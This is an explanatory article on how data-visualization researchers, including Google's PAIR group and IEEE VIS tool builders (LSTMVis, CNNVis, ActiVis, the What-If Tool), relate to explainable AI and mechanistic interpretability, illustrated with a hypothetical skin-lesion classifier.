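# Visualization research and Google's PAIR group between explainable AI and circuits-style interpretability

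## Explaining predictions and reverse-engineering networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Programmers don't write the rules it learns, so they can't simply read them back, and from about 2016 researchers put growing effort into making these networks understandable. Explainable AI (XAI) is research that gives the people who use, build or oversee a model reasons for its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network. Specialists in data visualization, several of them at Google, worked on both. Whether they joined the two fields depends on what the fields were and what counts as joining them.

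### What happens inside an image classifier

Suppose a clinic uses a network that takes a photograph of a skin mark and returns a probability that the mark is cancerous. The network receives the photograph as a grid of numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives.

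A layer consists of many small calculators, the neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common form is

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and a is the neuron's activation: the number it produces for this particular input. Take a neuron that looks at three neighbouring pixels with weights −1, 0 and 1 and a constant of −0.2. If the brightness of the pixels rises from 0.1 through 0.5 to 0.9, the activation is 0.6. If all three have brightness 0.5, the sum is −0.2 and the activation is zero. The neuron therefore detects an edge between dark and light. Image networks usually apply the same weights at every position of the picture, so that one detector searches for its edge everywhere, and this whole sheet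 of identical detectors is a channel. The word "unit" covers both cases, a single neuron or a single channel.

Later layers take the activations of earlier layers as their input, so a later unit can combine edges into a curve, or curves into something like a ragged border. The final layer produces one score for "cancerous" and one for "harmless". If the scores are 2.0 and 0.6, the usual conversion gives "cancerous" a probability of e²·⁰ / (e²·⁰ + e⁰·⁶), or about 80 percent.

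Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly running labelled photographs through it and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A trained network may have millions of weights, and none of them comes with a description. Researchers hope to find features in them, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. A network can spread one feature over several units or use one unit for several features, which makes features harder to find. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features more strictly, as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. They also argue that a feature need not match any idea a person already has. Such a mismatch is a serious obstacle for someone who has to explain a result to a patient, but only an inconvenience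 for someone who wants a complete account of the network.

### Why this prediction, and what computation?

A patient whose photograph a network rated 80 percent likely to show cancer may ask why they got this prediction, while an engineer may ask what computation produced it. These questions differ, as an example shows. Suppose the doctors who took the training photographs tended to place a ruler beside marks they already found worrying. The network could then have learned to associate rulers with cancer.

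The patient and her doctor need to know whether the ruler influenced this result. If it did, they should discount the number and look at the skin again. The engineer wants to know which units detect rulers, which weights connect them to the "cancerous" score, and whether suppressing those units changes the output as the diagram of connections predicts, for this photograph and for others.

Bereska and Gavves order the methods from the outside of the model inward. Behavioural methods alter the input and compare the outputs. For example, the doctor could crop out the ruler and see whether the probability falls. This works on any model, including one whose owner keeps the weights secret, but they judge that it gives no insight into the internal decision process. Attributional methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed. Most rely on gradients, which measure how fast a score changes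 when a pixel changes slightly. A saliency map colours the pixels according to these values. Raw gradients can change sharply with tiny changes to the picture, so some researchers average many of them. Concept-based methods search the activations for a human idea such as "ruler", for instance by training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect it. Mechanistic methods start from units and weights and work up to a causal account.

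The two authors compare the shift towards studying a network's internals to psychology's move from behaviourism, which studied only observable behaviour, to cognitive neuroscience. The comparison suits the engineer better than the patient, because how deep an explanation should go depends on its purpose. A full description of several million weights would not help the patient decide about a biopsy. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) draws on research in psychology and philosophy to argue similarly that complete explanations of complicated causal systems are burdensome, and that people explain things to one another by picking out the nearest cause.

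Explainable AI is easiest to define by its audiences and what they want. The patient and the doctor want to know how far to trust a result, and the engineer who maintains the classifier wants to debug it. The hospital's auditors want to hold someone accountable, so they need a reason they can check against the rules. According to Bereska and Gavves, attribution serves such purposes (validating decisions, compliance, trust and detecting bias) without requiring the audience to understand the network's structure.

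In Google's undated interview *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI*, the visualization researcher describes her job as helping people have "the right level of trust" in machine-learning systems. A saliency map that lights up the ruler succeeds by lowering the doctor's trust. Viégas also describes how Google Flights began alerting customers to the right time to buy a ticket, and customers wondered why they should believe it. The designers added a graph of how the price had moved over the past months, and she reports that people responded very well. This is the company's own account and includes no figures. The example is still useful because the graph gave customers evidence for judging the advice without showing anything about the model's internals.

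### Where the word "mechanistic" came from

Mechanistic interpretability has a clearer aim than explainable AI but a more confusing name. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the term to Chris Olah, who worked on the subject first at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. It grew out of the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. The goal of the opening article was to explain how neurons work in terms of their weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that machine learning at that time mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which were increasingly distrusted. They cite seven papers from 2016 to 2020 that criticize the maps. Olah wanted a term that would distinguish saliency methods from the analysis of circuits, which are groups of features and the weighted connections between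 them that carry out an identifiable computation. The evidence for this motive is his own confirmation in 2024, which is a good guide to what he meant, though he was looking back over four years.

An explicit definition followed in 2021, after several members of the group had moved to Anthropic. Nelson Elhage and colleagues there compared their work on transformers, the network design behind current language models, to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison became common, but it didn't specify which methods count, and the meaning broadened. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current senses. The right-hand column below applies each to a saliency map of the clinic's photograph.

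| Sense of "mechanistic" | Work it covers | Does the saliency map count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms leading from input to output through the network's intermediate representations | No |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals, such as its activations or weights | No, because it describes the input |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | Only if a member of that community made it |
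| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

Some researchers use an even stricter definition of "mechanistic" than the narrow technical one. Olah's colleagues at Anthropic found that some language models continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B" using induction heads, components that look back for an earlier "A" and attend to whatever followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe count this as a mechanistic explanation. Under the stricter definition, an explanation must also show how the model recognizes the repeating pattern and how it turns the retrieved "B" into a prediction, covering every causal step from input to output. Most early work in the field does not meet this definition.

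The cultural senses have their own history. When Olah's group turned from images to language in 2021, specialists in natural-language processing had been probing networks and analysing neurons since about 2016, and had held their own workshop since 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe, whose earlier papers belong to that older tradition, describe newcomers concerned about AI risk who published mostly on blogs and forums until mid-2023, and established researchers who complained that their methods were being reinvented. They do not treat visualization researchers as a separate group. They also note that mechanistic researchers are again using gradient-based attribution, the family of methods from which Olah wished to distinguish his own, which makes a sharp boundary harder to draw. Bereska and Gavves distinguish the field by its ambition and its motivation by AI safety, which are closer to traits of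 a community than to a method.

### A conference, a journal and a group at Google

Visualization researchers had their own institutions. Their main yearly conference is IEEE VIS, sponsored by IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Some of the work there belongs to visual analytics, in which a person analyses data through linked interactive displays supported by automatic computation. For the skin classifier, such a system might list the photographs on one side and the activations of a chosen layer on the other. An engineer could then select all the photographs with rulers and immediately see which channels they activate in common.

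Distill, which published the Circuits thread, was an online machine-learning journal that ran from 2017 until its editors suspended it in 2021. Its articles were web pages, many with interactive figures, which made it a natural outlet for people who considered good diagrams part of the research.

The third institution is People + AI Research, or PAIR. Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) announced it in *PAIR* on 10 July 2017 as an initiative to study and redesign the ways people interact with AI systems. Both were senior staff research scientists in Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group, and had come to AI from visualization. Viégas earned a master's degree and a doctorate in data visualization at the MIT Media Lab, then joined IBM, where she met Martin Wattenberg. They founded a startup together, and Google hired them. They also made art from data, some of it now in the permanent collection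 of the Museum of Modern Art in New York. PAIR's third founder, Jess Holbrook, was a user experience researcher.

The announcement divided PAIR's work by audience. The founders asked what tools and teaching materials would make machine-learning systems easier for engineers and researchers to build and understand. They also asked how AI could support the work of domain experts such as doctors, designers, farmers and musicians, and how to make the technology inclusive for everyday users. Engadget's *Google’s ‘PAIR’ project wants AI and humans to get along* reported an initial full-time staff of twelve, with Brendan Meade of Harvard and Hal Abelson of MIT as outside collaborators. The first releases, Facets Overview and Facets Dive, visualized training data. They would have helped the clinic's engineers notice the rulers before training a model, but they did not show what happened inside a network.

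Within eighteen months, PAIR was working on both explaining predictions and reverse-engineering networks. *How we worked to make AI for everyone in 2018* (Viégas, Holbrook and Wattenberg, 2018) describes the What-If Tool, which lets a user change a data point and see how the prediction changes, and a technique for describing a network's inner workings through human concepts, such as the stripes by which it recognizes a zebra. The review also covers TensorFlow.js, a library for running models in a web browser, and a model of earthquake aftershocks whose analysis suggested new directions to human researchers.

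PAIR still exists, but its leaders and emphasis have changed. Dixon and Terry (2023), writing as its co-leads in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, described it as part of Google Research's Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team. They reported a new version of the Learning Interpretability Tool, a program for inspecting and debugging models, but devoted much of the article to generative AI: tools for writing prompts, a study of artists who use image generators, and classifiers of toxic language that need as few as 80 examples. One of PAIR's interactive essays from that period addresses the problem of the ruler. It shows that saliency maps can expose some accidental associations in a dataset, but that subtle or sporadic biases are hard to see in them.

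PAIR's website (Google, *We are Designers*, copy from 30 June 2026) describes a multidisciplinary team that explores "the human side of AI" through research, tools, design frameworks and work with communities. The team offers a guidebook for product designers, the interactive essays, a podcast, and open-source tools meant to make models more understandable, reliable and fair. The description does not mention reverse engineering. Recent work published under PAIR's name fits this description. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform for live experiments in which groups of people and language models talk, negotiate or vote together. Over twelve months, 88 experimenters used it with 9,195 participants. The code is in PAIR's public repository, and Dixon is one of the paper's authors.

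PAIR's current place within Google is less certain. The platform paper lists Google DeepMind as the employer of five of its seven authors, and Bhatia (2026), in *How Google DeepMind is advancing multi-party AI research with Deliberate Lab*, calls the team "Google DeepMind PAIR". Bhatia was writing for Prolific, which recruits participants for such experiments and was promoting its part in them. PAIR's own site places the team only "at Google".

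### Three versions of the claim

Visualization research may have connected explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability through researchers who did both kinds of work and carried ideas from one to the other. PAIR's founders are obvious candidates. Careers are easy to document, but researchers can change subject and employer without bringing many ideas with them, so establishing the connection also requires evidence of which ideas they carried over.

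The claim may also be that techniques moved between the fields, with a display or method built to explain predictions becoming a tool for analysing circuits, or the reverse. The return of gradient-based attribution among mechanistic researchers is one such move, but it does not by itself show that visualization researchers contributed to it.

The most demanding version of the claim that visualization research joined the two fields would require work that meets both fields' standards of evidence. Researchers can test an explanation built for users by whether people understand more or decide better with it. They can test a proposed circuit by intervention, which means changing an activation inside the network and checking that the output changes as predicted. In the clinic, an account of the ruler would pass both tests if it helped a doctor set aside a wrong result and let an engineer correctly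 predict what happens to the 80 percent when the ruler channel is switched off.

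## Interactive views of network internals at IEEE VIS

Visualization researchers who wanted to see inside a network usually built visual analytics systems, and the IEEE VIS community produced several well-known ones from 2016 onward. In these systems, selecting something in one display changes the others, and the user can select, filter and regroup the data in response to what appears.

An engineer at the skin clinic might use such a system to notice that one channel is active on many photographs that the network rated as cancerous, and guess that it detects rulers. She selects the photographs with rulers, and a second display shows their activations beside those of photographs without rulers. The channel is also active on several pictures that show dark hairs but no ruler, so she changes her guess to "thin straight lines" and selects a new set of photographs.

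A static figure could show one of these comparisons, but its maker would have to choose which. An automatic explanation, such as a saliency map, comes from a fixed calculation, so every user gets the same result for the same photograph. In visual analytics, the result depends on what the analyst thinks to select. That helps when nobody yet knows what to look for, but two analysts can also reach different accounts of the same network. In their survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) observe that the machine-learning researchers who invented heat maps and synthetic images rarely made them interactive, because their contribution was the algorithm.

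### LSTMVis: from a phrase to similar passages

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time. It keeps a list of activations, the hidden state, and updates the list at every word:

hₜ = RNN(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is a list of numbers that represents the current word, and hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state after the previous word. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a variant that carries information over longer distances. When trained as a language model, it uses the hidden state to give every possible next word a probability. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool built at Harvard for finding out what the hidden units keep track of. The tool is meant to let users form a hypothesis about the units, refine or reject it, and compare models and datasets.

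The tool draws each hidden unit as a line across the sentence, and the line's height at each word shows the unit's activation. The user drags the mouse across a phrase and sets a threshold, ℓ. A unit is "on" at a word if its activation is at least ℓ, and the tool keeps the units that are on throughout the phrase. The user can also require the units to be off at the word just before the phrase or just after it. Strobelt and colleagues demonstrate this on the phrase "a little prince", which follows the word "of" and ends at a full stop. The activations in this table are invented, and show how the selection narrows as the user raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 and then requires the units to be off before and after the phrase.

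| Unit | of | a | little | prince | . | What happens to the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Stays in the selection throughout |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Drops out when the threshold rises to 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Drops out when units must be off at "of" |
| D | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Drops out when units must be off at the full stop |

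The tool then searches a large body of text for other passages that have the same units on. For a passage running from word a to word b, it collects the set

S₂ = {c : hₜ,c ≥ ℓ for every t from a to b}

where c is the number of a unit. It compares this set with S₁, the units that the user selected, and ranks passages by the size of the overlap, |S₁ ∩ S₂|. Between passages with equal overlap, the one with fewer additional active units comes first. Suppose the user selected seven units. A passage that has all seven on and three others ranks above a passage with the seven and twenty others, and both rank above a passage with only six of the seven. The user sees the fifty best matches, one per row, and can colour their words by known annotations such as parts of speech.

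Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a language model with two layers and 650 hidden units. They had trained it only to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with grammatical annotations. They selected "a very marked improvement" and required the units to switch off at "improvement". The matches they show are all noun phrases, though they begin with different words. Selecting "has invited" returned verb phrases. These results suggested that the network had learned to distinguish noun phrases from verb phrases although nobody had trained it to do so.

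The researchers write that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" such a hypothesis, so they checked it another way. For every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled part of the corpus, they recorded which units were on. They then used principal component analysis, which compresses long lists of numbers into a few coordinates while keeping as much of the variation as possible, and plotted each phrase as a point. The noun phrases and verb phrases separated. This is much better evidence than fifty matches to one convenient phrase, because it covers every labelled phrase.

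The plot still does not establish what the units represent. In the example, they were on during "a very marked" and off at "improvement". They might mark the inside of a noun phrase, but the pattern fits equally well if they signal that a noun is still to come, which would be useful for predicting the next word. Either way, the search would return noun phrases and the plot would probably show two groups.

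The researchers tested the method on an artificial language whose structure they knew. Its strings consist of brackets and digits, and each digit is the number of brackets open at that point, up to four. After they trained an LSTM on such strings and selected a stretch at depth four, the tool returned other stretches at depth four, of varying length. Selecting and matching can therefore recover structure that is present in the data. In a model trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, single units switched on at the start of a familiar chord progression and off when it resolved. In text and biological data, however, the researchers rarely found single units with a clear meaning, apart from a few for quotation marks, brackets and commas. The same difficulty later led researchers to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a few active features from a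 large learned set, and to visual tools for browsing those features.

### CNNVis: finding out why training failed

For image classifiers the first obstacle is size, since a network may have thousands of neurons in each layer and millions of connections. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a system from Tsinghua University, CNNVis, that condenses a network into a layered graph. It groups neighbouring layers and picks one to represent each group. For each neuron in that layer it then computes the average activation over the training images of each class, which gives one number per class:

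aₙ = [aₙ(c₁), aₙ(c₂), …, aₙ(cₘ)]

In the skin classifier, a neuron might average 0.9 on cancerous marks and 0.1 on harmless ones. An automatic method clusters neurons with similar averages, on the stated assumption that they have similar roles. This assumption can fail. For example, if doctors placed rulers and drew pen marks beside the spots that worried them, a ruler neuron and an ink neuron would have nearly the same averages and would be put in the same cluster. The user can drag a misplaced neuron to another cluster, as one expert did when he found a colour detector among the stripe detectors.

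Each cluster appears as a box that can show the image patches that activate its neurons most strongly, with more important neurons drawn larger, or a grid of average activations by class. Lines between boxes represent connections. CNNVis averages the positive and negative weights between two clusters separately, because weights of 0.8 and −0.8 would otherwise average to zero and hide two strong influences. It bundles connections with similarly large weights and hides weak ones unless the user asks for them.

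The most instructive use of CNNVis was to examine a network that failed to train well. The original network had ten convolutional layers, which apply the same detectors at every position of the image, and two further layers. It sorted the small colour pictures of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes with an error of about 11.3 percent. One of the experts working with the team then replaced its output function and the measure of error used in training, and training stalled well short of good accuracy. He opened a snapshot of the new network and coloured the connections by how much their weights were changing. Below the top two layers, the weights hardly changed. He then coloured the connections by the weights themselves and saw that the overwhelming majority were negative. He also found whole clusters of neurons whose activations were zero for every class, and the share of such neurons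 grew towards the higher layers.

A neuron's activation is never below zero, so the neurons in the next layer never receive negative inputs. With inputs of 0.4 and 0.7, weights of −0.5 and −0.3 and no constant term, the sum is −0.41 and the activation is zero. Training doesn't change a neuron's weights while its output is zero, so a network full of such neurons stops learning. The expert added batch normalization, which rescales the values entering each activation function, expecting that they would no longer be mostly negative. The repaired network reached an average error of 9.43 percent. He had earlier tried to find the fault by printing debugging information, but gave up.

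Here an interpretation of the display led to a change that worked, but this is an imperfect test of the diagnosis. Batch normalization helps many networks train, and Liu and colleagues themselves introduce normalization as a way to speed up training and make it less likely to get stuck. The network might therefore have recovered even if negative weights had not been the cause. Checking whether the repaired network's activations had stopped being negative would have tested the explanation more directly, but the paper does not report such a check.

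Another expert used CNNVis to compare networks of different depths. The network with seven convolutional layers had an error of 11.94 percent, the one with ten had 11.33 and the one with twenty had 14.77. In the deepest network, he saw that almost all the weights in several consecutive layers were positive. Positive weights applied to inputs that are never negative give sums that are almost always positive, and max(0, x) passes a positive sum through unchanged. Such layers are close to linear, and a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single one, so he concluded that some were redundant. The error rates came from ordinary testing, but the display gave him a possible reason for them, which he could act on by removing particular layers.

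### ActiVis: comparing single cases with groups

Engineers at Facebook worked with models that took many kinds of data and with training sets that could reach billions of rows. *ActiVis* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) reports design sessions with more than 15 of the company's researchers, engineers and data scientists. Some checked a model by following a single example whose correct label they knew, such as "Let's take a cab" for a model that detects a need for transport. Others compared groups of examples, such as articles on different topics. With existing tools, they had to choose between the two approaches.

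ActiVis puts both into one grid. Each column is a neuron, and each row is either a single example or the average of a group. The system computes the group averages from a table A of activations, with one row per example and one column per neuron, and a table S that records which examples belong to which group. The product SᵀA sums the activations of each group's members, and dividing by the group's size gives the average. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the method remains practical for very large datasets. Engineers turn on the system by adding three function calls to their code.

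Averages can hide differences between examples. A neuron with activations of 0.9 and 0.1 on two questions has the same average as a neuron with 0.5 on both. One researcher at Facebook asked for more detail than averages. The team first added statistics such as the variance, but other researchers warned that these could also mislead. The final version therefore has a second display, which uses t-SNE to place examples with similar activations close together on a plane. Pointing at a group in the grid highlights its members in this display.

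Kahng and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented user, Susan, who has trained a network to sort questions into six categories. She starts with the activations in the last layer before the output. The six categories look distinct in the grid but are not clearly separated in the t-SNE plot, which suggests to her that the network makes mistakes. The list of results shows that it misclassifies many questions about numbers. She adds two of these to the grid beside two that the network classified correctly, and their activations look very different. The network mistook many of the misclassified questions for requests for a description, and Susan notices that these often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She adds a new row to the grid for all questions that begin this way. She sees no pattern in its activations, so she suspects that the network hasn't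 learned to tell the different kinds of "What is" question apart, and she trains new versions that take longer word sequences into account.

Susan uses the system as designed, selecting, comparing and revising, and the activations help her from the start by prompting her to look for mistakes. But she finds the "What is" pattern by reading misclassified questions, which requires only inputs and outputs. Her explanation, that the network had not learned a distinction, is based on seeing no pattern in one row of the grid. A group average can show no pattern even when the network does distinguish the members of the group, as in the example of 0.9 and 0.1.

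### Who the displays were for

Hohman and colleagues organize the field around six questions. ActiVis, for example, helps engineers and data scientists (who) at Facebook (where) interpret and debug models (why) by showing activations (what) in a grid and a scatter plot (how) after training (when). The survey's other reasons for visualizing include choosing among several models and teaching the basic ideas of deep learning. Its list of things to display includes a network's overall architecture, its weights, single units, groups of examples and summary measures such as accuracy. Its methods include interactive experiments in which a user changes the input to see what happens, an approach that PAIR took up in the What-If Tool. Two of the survey's four writers, Minsuk Kahng and Duen Horng Chau, had also built ActiVis.

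The survey sorts users into three overlapping groups by how much they know about deep learning. Model developers build and train networks for a living. Model users have some technical background but are new to neural networks, and may adapt an existing one to their own task. Non-experts, who include everyone using a consumer product with AI in it, usually have no prior knowledge of deep learning. The boundaries are loose. Hohman and colleagues discuss LSTMVis under model users, but Strobelt and colleagues designed it for people who develop new architectures or train known ones on new data, and left for future work those who only apply a finished network.

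In the clinic, the engineer belongs to the first or second group and the patient to the third. Most interactive tools for non-experts teach what a neural network is. One example is TensorFlow Playground, a web page where visitors train a tiny network. *CNN Explainer* (2020) makes the same distinction between experts and non-experts. It presents a teaching tool for learners and describes LSTMVis and Summit, a later system that summarizes the features a network has learned and how they interact, as aids for experts. Neither a teaching tool nor an expert's debugging tool shows a patient why the network gave her photograph 80 percent.

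VISxAI (2018), a workshop at IEEE VIS that first met in Berlin on 22 October 2018, tried to reach a wider public. Its call for contributions, *VISxAI workshop CfP* (Strobelt, 2018), asked mainly for "explainables", which are blog posts or computational notebooks with a visual, interactive narrative meant to give readers a real understanding of a machine-learning technique or application. The workshop also accepted position papers of up to six pages and planned to invite the best contributors to submit extended versions to Distill. Its five organizers included Strobelt, Chau and PAIR's co-founder Fernanda Viégas, so builders of LSTMVis and ActiVis worked with a leader of the Google group on a format they all considered useful.

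VISxAI's *7th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2024) gives the workshop's goal as prompting interactive pieces that explain how AI techniques work. IEEE VIS's *VISxAI* (2025) lists Strobelt and Fred Hohman, the survey's first author, among the chairs of the eighth edition. Explaining a technique differs from explaining what a particular trained network has learned. A good interactive article on t-SNE teaches readers how the method arranges points, but not whether a cluster in Susan's plot means anything.

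### How the researchers tested the systems

| System | Evidence in the paper | Who used the system | Checks beyond the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMVis | Worked examples, a genomics collaboration, web statistics over 300 days | The developers, a genomics researcher, visitors to the website | A plot of every labelled phrase; an artificial language with a known structure |
| CNNVis | Case studies of network design and of failed training | Experts from the six-person team that helped to design it; three of the six are co-authors | Error rates of the trained networks |
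| ActiVis | Three 60-minute sessions and two scenarios with invented users | Three Facebook engineers and data scientists | None reported |

This mix is typical. Hohman and colleagues found that researchers often interviewed experts before building a system and then demonstrated it with example uses, but only some tested its usefulness and usability in user studies. They add that most machine-learning papers on interpretation had no user studies.

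The field worked this way because its users were specialists with their own models and open-ended problems, so there was no common task on which to score them. Kahng and colleagues let each participant bring a model and a dataset from daily work, which made the sessions more realistic but harder to compare. Strobelt and colleagues followed Ben Shneiderman and Catherine Plaisant's advice to observe visualization tools with more users and over longer periods, and put LSTMVis online in June 2016 before publishing their paper. About 5,600 people visited in the first week, and the site had about 19,500 page views after 300 days. Only about 10 percent of users tried the demonstration, and most of them stayed with the datasets from the introductory video. More than 95 people had copied the code to modify it.

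The release also led to the rows of annotations that now run beneath the text, which visitors had requested. The genomics researcher contacted the team after seeing the release. With LSTMVis he discovered that one layer of his network used very few of its available units and that another suffered from a badly aligned earlier layer. The display can establish findings like these by itself, because it shows when a unit never activates on the recorded data.

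Claims about meaning need stronger evidence than a user session or an expert's praise. In one of the ActiVis sessions, a data scientist whom the paper calls Carol saw that texts with very different content produced unexpectedly similar activations and that some neurons never activated. She decided to change the training settings, supposing that this would improve the model. Kahng and colleagues present this as an insight made possible by the system, but they do not report whether the model improved. The session shows that a user can form a hypothesis with ActiVis within an hour, but not how often such hypotheses are right. The expert's praise for CNNVis has the same limit, since a person can be just as pleased with a plausible wrong explanation as with a correct one.

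A stronger study could plant a fault by training the skin classifier on photographs in which rulers appear only beside cancerous marks. Some engineers could then look for the problem using the system, and others using ordinary accuracy figures. Researchers could count how many in each group identified the ruler and how many confidently named something else. Of the three papers' tests, the one with the bracket language comes closest to this, but the researchers knew the answer before they selected the phrase.

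LSTMVis, ActiVis and CNNVis were not built to switch a unit off and run the network again, because they work from saved data. LSTMVis reads files of activations that the user has already recorded, and Strobelt and colleagues kept it completely separate from the software that runs the network so that it would work with any recurrent model. ActiVis displays activations saved by the training process, and CNNVis examines a snapshot. To decide between the two readings of the noun-phrase units, a researcher could set them to zero halfway through "a very marked" and see whether a noun becomes less likely as the next word. Without this kind of test, the displays can show that a pattern of activations accompanies a property of the input, but not that the network's output depends on that pattern. CNNVis is somewhat closer to circuits research because it shows the weights between groups of neurons as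 well as their activations.

Later work in visual analytics kept this style of evaluation, but some of it moved away from network internals. *KnowledgeVIS* (Coscia and Endert, 2024) presents a system that lets users write several fill-in-the-blank sentences and compare the words that language models supply. It is a black-box tool that uses only the models' inputs and outputs. Coscia and Endert note that researchers still dispute whether attention weights, the internal numbers that determine how much a model draws on each earlier or later word, can explain its predictions. They offer testing the model from outside as an alternative. Their evidence is three use cases and an evaluation with six specialists in language processing.

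## Testing a model by changing its inputs

The simplest way to study a model is to change its input and see what happens to the output. The doctor who crops the ruler out of a photograph does this, as does a KnowledgeVIS user who rewrites a sentence. PAIR built its two main tools for inspecting models around this procedure. The What-If Tool, launched in 2018, works only with inputs and outputs. The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), released in 2020, can also display some of a model's internals if the developer makes them available.

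According to *The What-If Tool*, Google Research's launch announcement, people who wanted to test such changes often had to write one-off code for each model. This was slow and excluded anyone who could not program. The new tool required no code and ran inside TensorBoard, a web application that developers already used to monitor their models.

### Changing one record

In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) demonstrate the tool on 500 United States census records and two models that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. One model is a neural network, and the other is a linear classifier, which gives every field a fixed weight and adds up the results. The tool draws each person as a dot whose position shows both models' scores, so people on whom the models agree lie near the diagonal.

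The researchers pick a person with a capital gain of $3,411 on whom the two models disagree. The linear classifier predicts the higher income, but the network gives it a score of 0.336, below the usual threshold of 0.5. When the researchers change the capital gain to $20,000 and run the models again, the network's score rises to 0.991 and the models agree.

Only one field changed in this experiment, so the change in the score must come from that field. The experiment tests only the model, however, and a person who really received a larger capital gain might differ in many other ways too.

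### The most similar record with a different prediction

A user may also want to know what would have to be different for the model to predict the higher income. Many changes could have that effect, so the What-If Tool finds the most similar record in the loaded data that received the other prediction. Wexler and colleagues call this a counterfactual example, a term they take from Sandra Wachter's work on automated decisions. They warn that Judea Pearl uses "counterfactual" differently. In his theory of causation, it means what would have happened to the same person if something had been different, whereas the tool's counterfactual example is a different person.

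To find the most similar record, the tool needs a measure of distance. It calculates one for each field:

- for a number, d = |x − y| / s
- for a category, d = 0 if x = y, and otherwise d = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

Here x and y are the two records' values, and s is the field's standard deviation across the dataset. Each p is the share of records that have a particular value, so the sum of squares is the probability that two randomly chosen records have the same value. The tool then combines the distances of all the fields, either by adding them (L1) or by taking the square root of the sum of their squares (L2).

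In an invented example, a 40-year-old clerk who works 40 hours a week receives a negative prediction, and two people in the data, Paul and Rosa, receive a positive one. The standard deviation is 12 years for age and 10 hours for working time. The dataset has ten equally common occupations, so a mismatch in occupation counts as 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

| Field | Paul | Paul's distance | Rosa | Rosa's distance |
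|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 46 | 6 / 12 = 0.5 | 40 | 0 |
| Hours per week | 45 | 5 / 10 = 0.5 | 48 | 8 / 10 = 0.8 |
| Occupation | Clerk | 0 | Driver | 0.1 |
| L1 total | | 1.0 | | 0.9 |
| L2 total | | 0.71 | | 0.81 |

The counterfactual example is Rosa under L1 and Paul under L2, which penalizes one large difference more heavily than two moderate ones. Wexler and colleagues made L1 the default because they consider it more intuitive for non-experts, and added L2 because early users asked for it. Which person counts as most similar but with the other result therefore depends on the choice of distance measure, which the data cannot determine.

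Under the rule for categories, a mismatch on a field with two equally common values adds 0.5 to the distance, while a mismatch on a field with 500 equally common values adds only 0.002. The search therefore favors people who differ in a field with many values, whether or not the user would consider that difference small. Version 1.4, which Wexler announced in *What-If Tool 1.4 released* in September 2019, lets users write their own distance function. It also extends counterfactual examples to models that predict a number. Such models have no opposite class, so the user specifies how far apart the two predictions must be.

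### One field across its whole range

In the census example, raising the person's capital gain from 3,411 to 20,000 changed the network's prediction to positive, yet the nearest counterfactual example is someone with a capital gain of 0 who is slightly younger and works more hours a week. This is puzzling because, if a larger gain raises the score, one would expect a smaller gain to lower it.

To make a partial dependence plot, the tool takes one record, replaces the value of a single field with a series of other values, runs the model on each version and draws a line through the scores. The linear classifier's line for capital gain moves in only one direction, but the network gives a small gain a lower score than either no gain or a large one.

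A linear classifier cannot produce this shape, because it has only one weight for the field, but a network needs only two neurons to do it. Let x be the capital gain in thousands of dollars, and suppose the field adds the following amount to the score:

−1 × max(0, x) + 2 × max(0, x − 5)

With these invented weights, and with gains in thousands, a gain of 0 adds 0 to the score, a gain of 3.411 adds −3.411, and a gain of 20 adds −20 + 30 = 10. Moving from 3,411 to either 0 or 20,000 therefore raises the score.

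The dataset suggests how the network could have learned this pattern. Ninety percent of the people in it have a capital gain of 0, and a few have gains of up to 100,000. Because people with no gain make up so much of the dataset, their share of high earners must be close to the overall share. If a quarter of all the people earned $50,000 or more, for example, then between 17 and 28 percent of those with no gain would. A capital gain of 0 is therefore weak evidence about income, while a small positive gain can be strong evidence.

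Wexler and colleagues describe the network's treatment of zero capital gain in two ways that do not quite agree. In the main text, they write that no capital gain indicates a high income, just as a large gain does. In the plot's caption, they write that it does not necessarily indicate either a high or a low income. The caption fits better with the fact that 90 percent of the values are zero, and with their remark elsewhere that the network learns to essentially ignore the zeros. The counterfactual example cannot show which description is right, because that person's age and working hours may also have raised the score. A user could test this for the original person by setting the capital gain to 0 and leaving the other fields unchanged.

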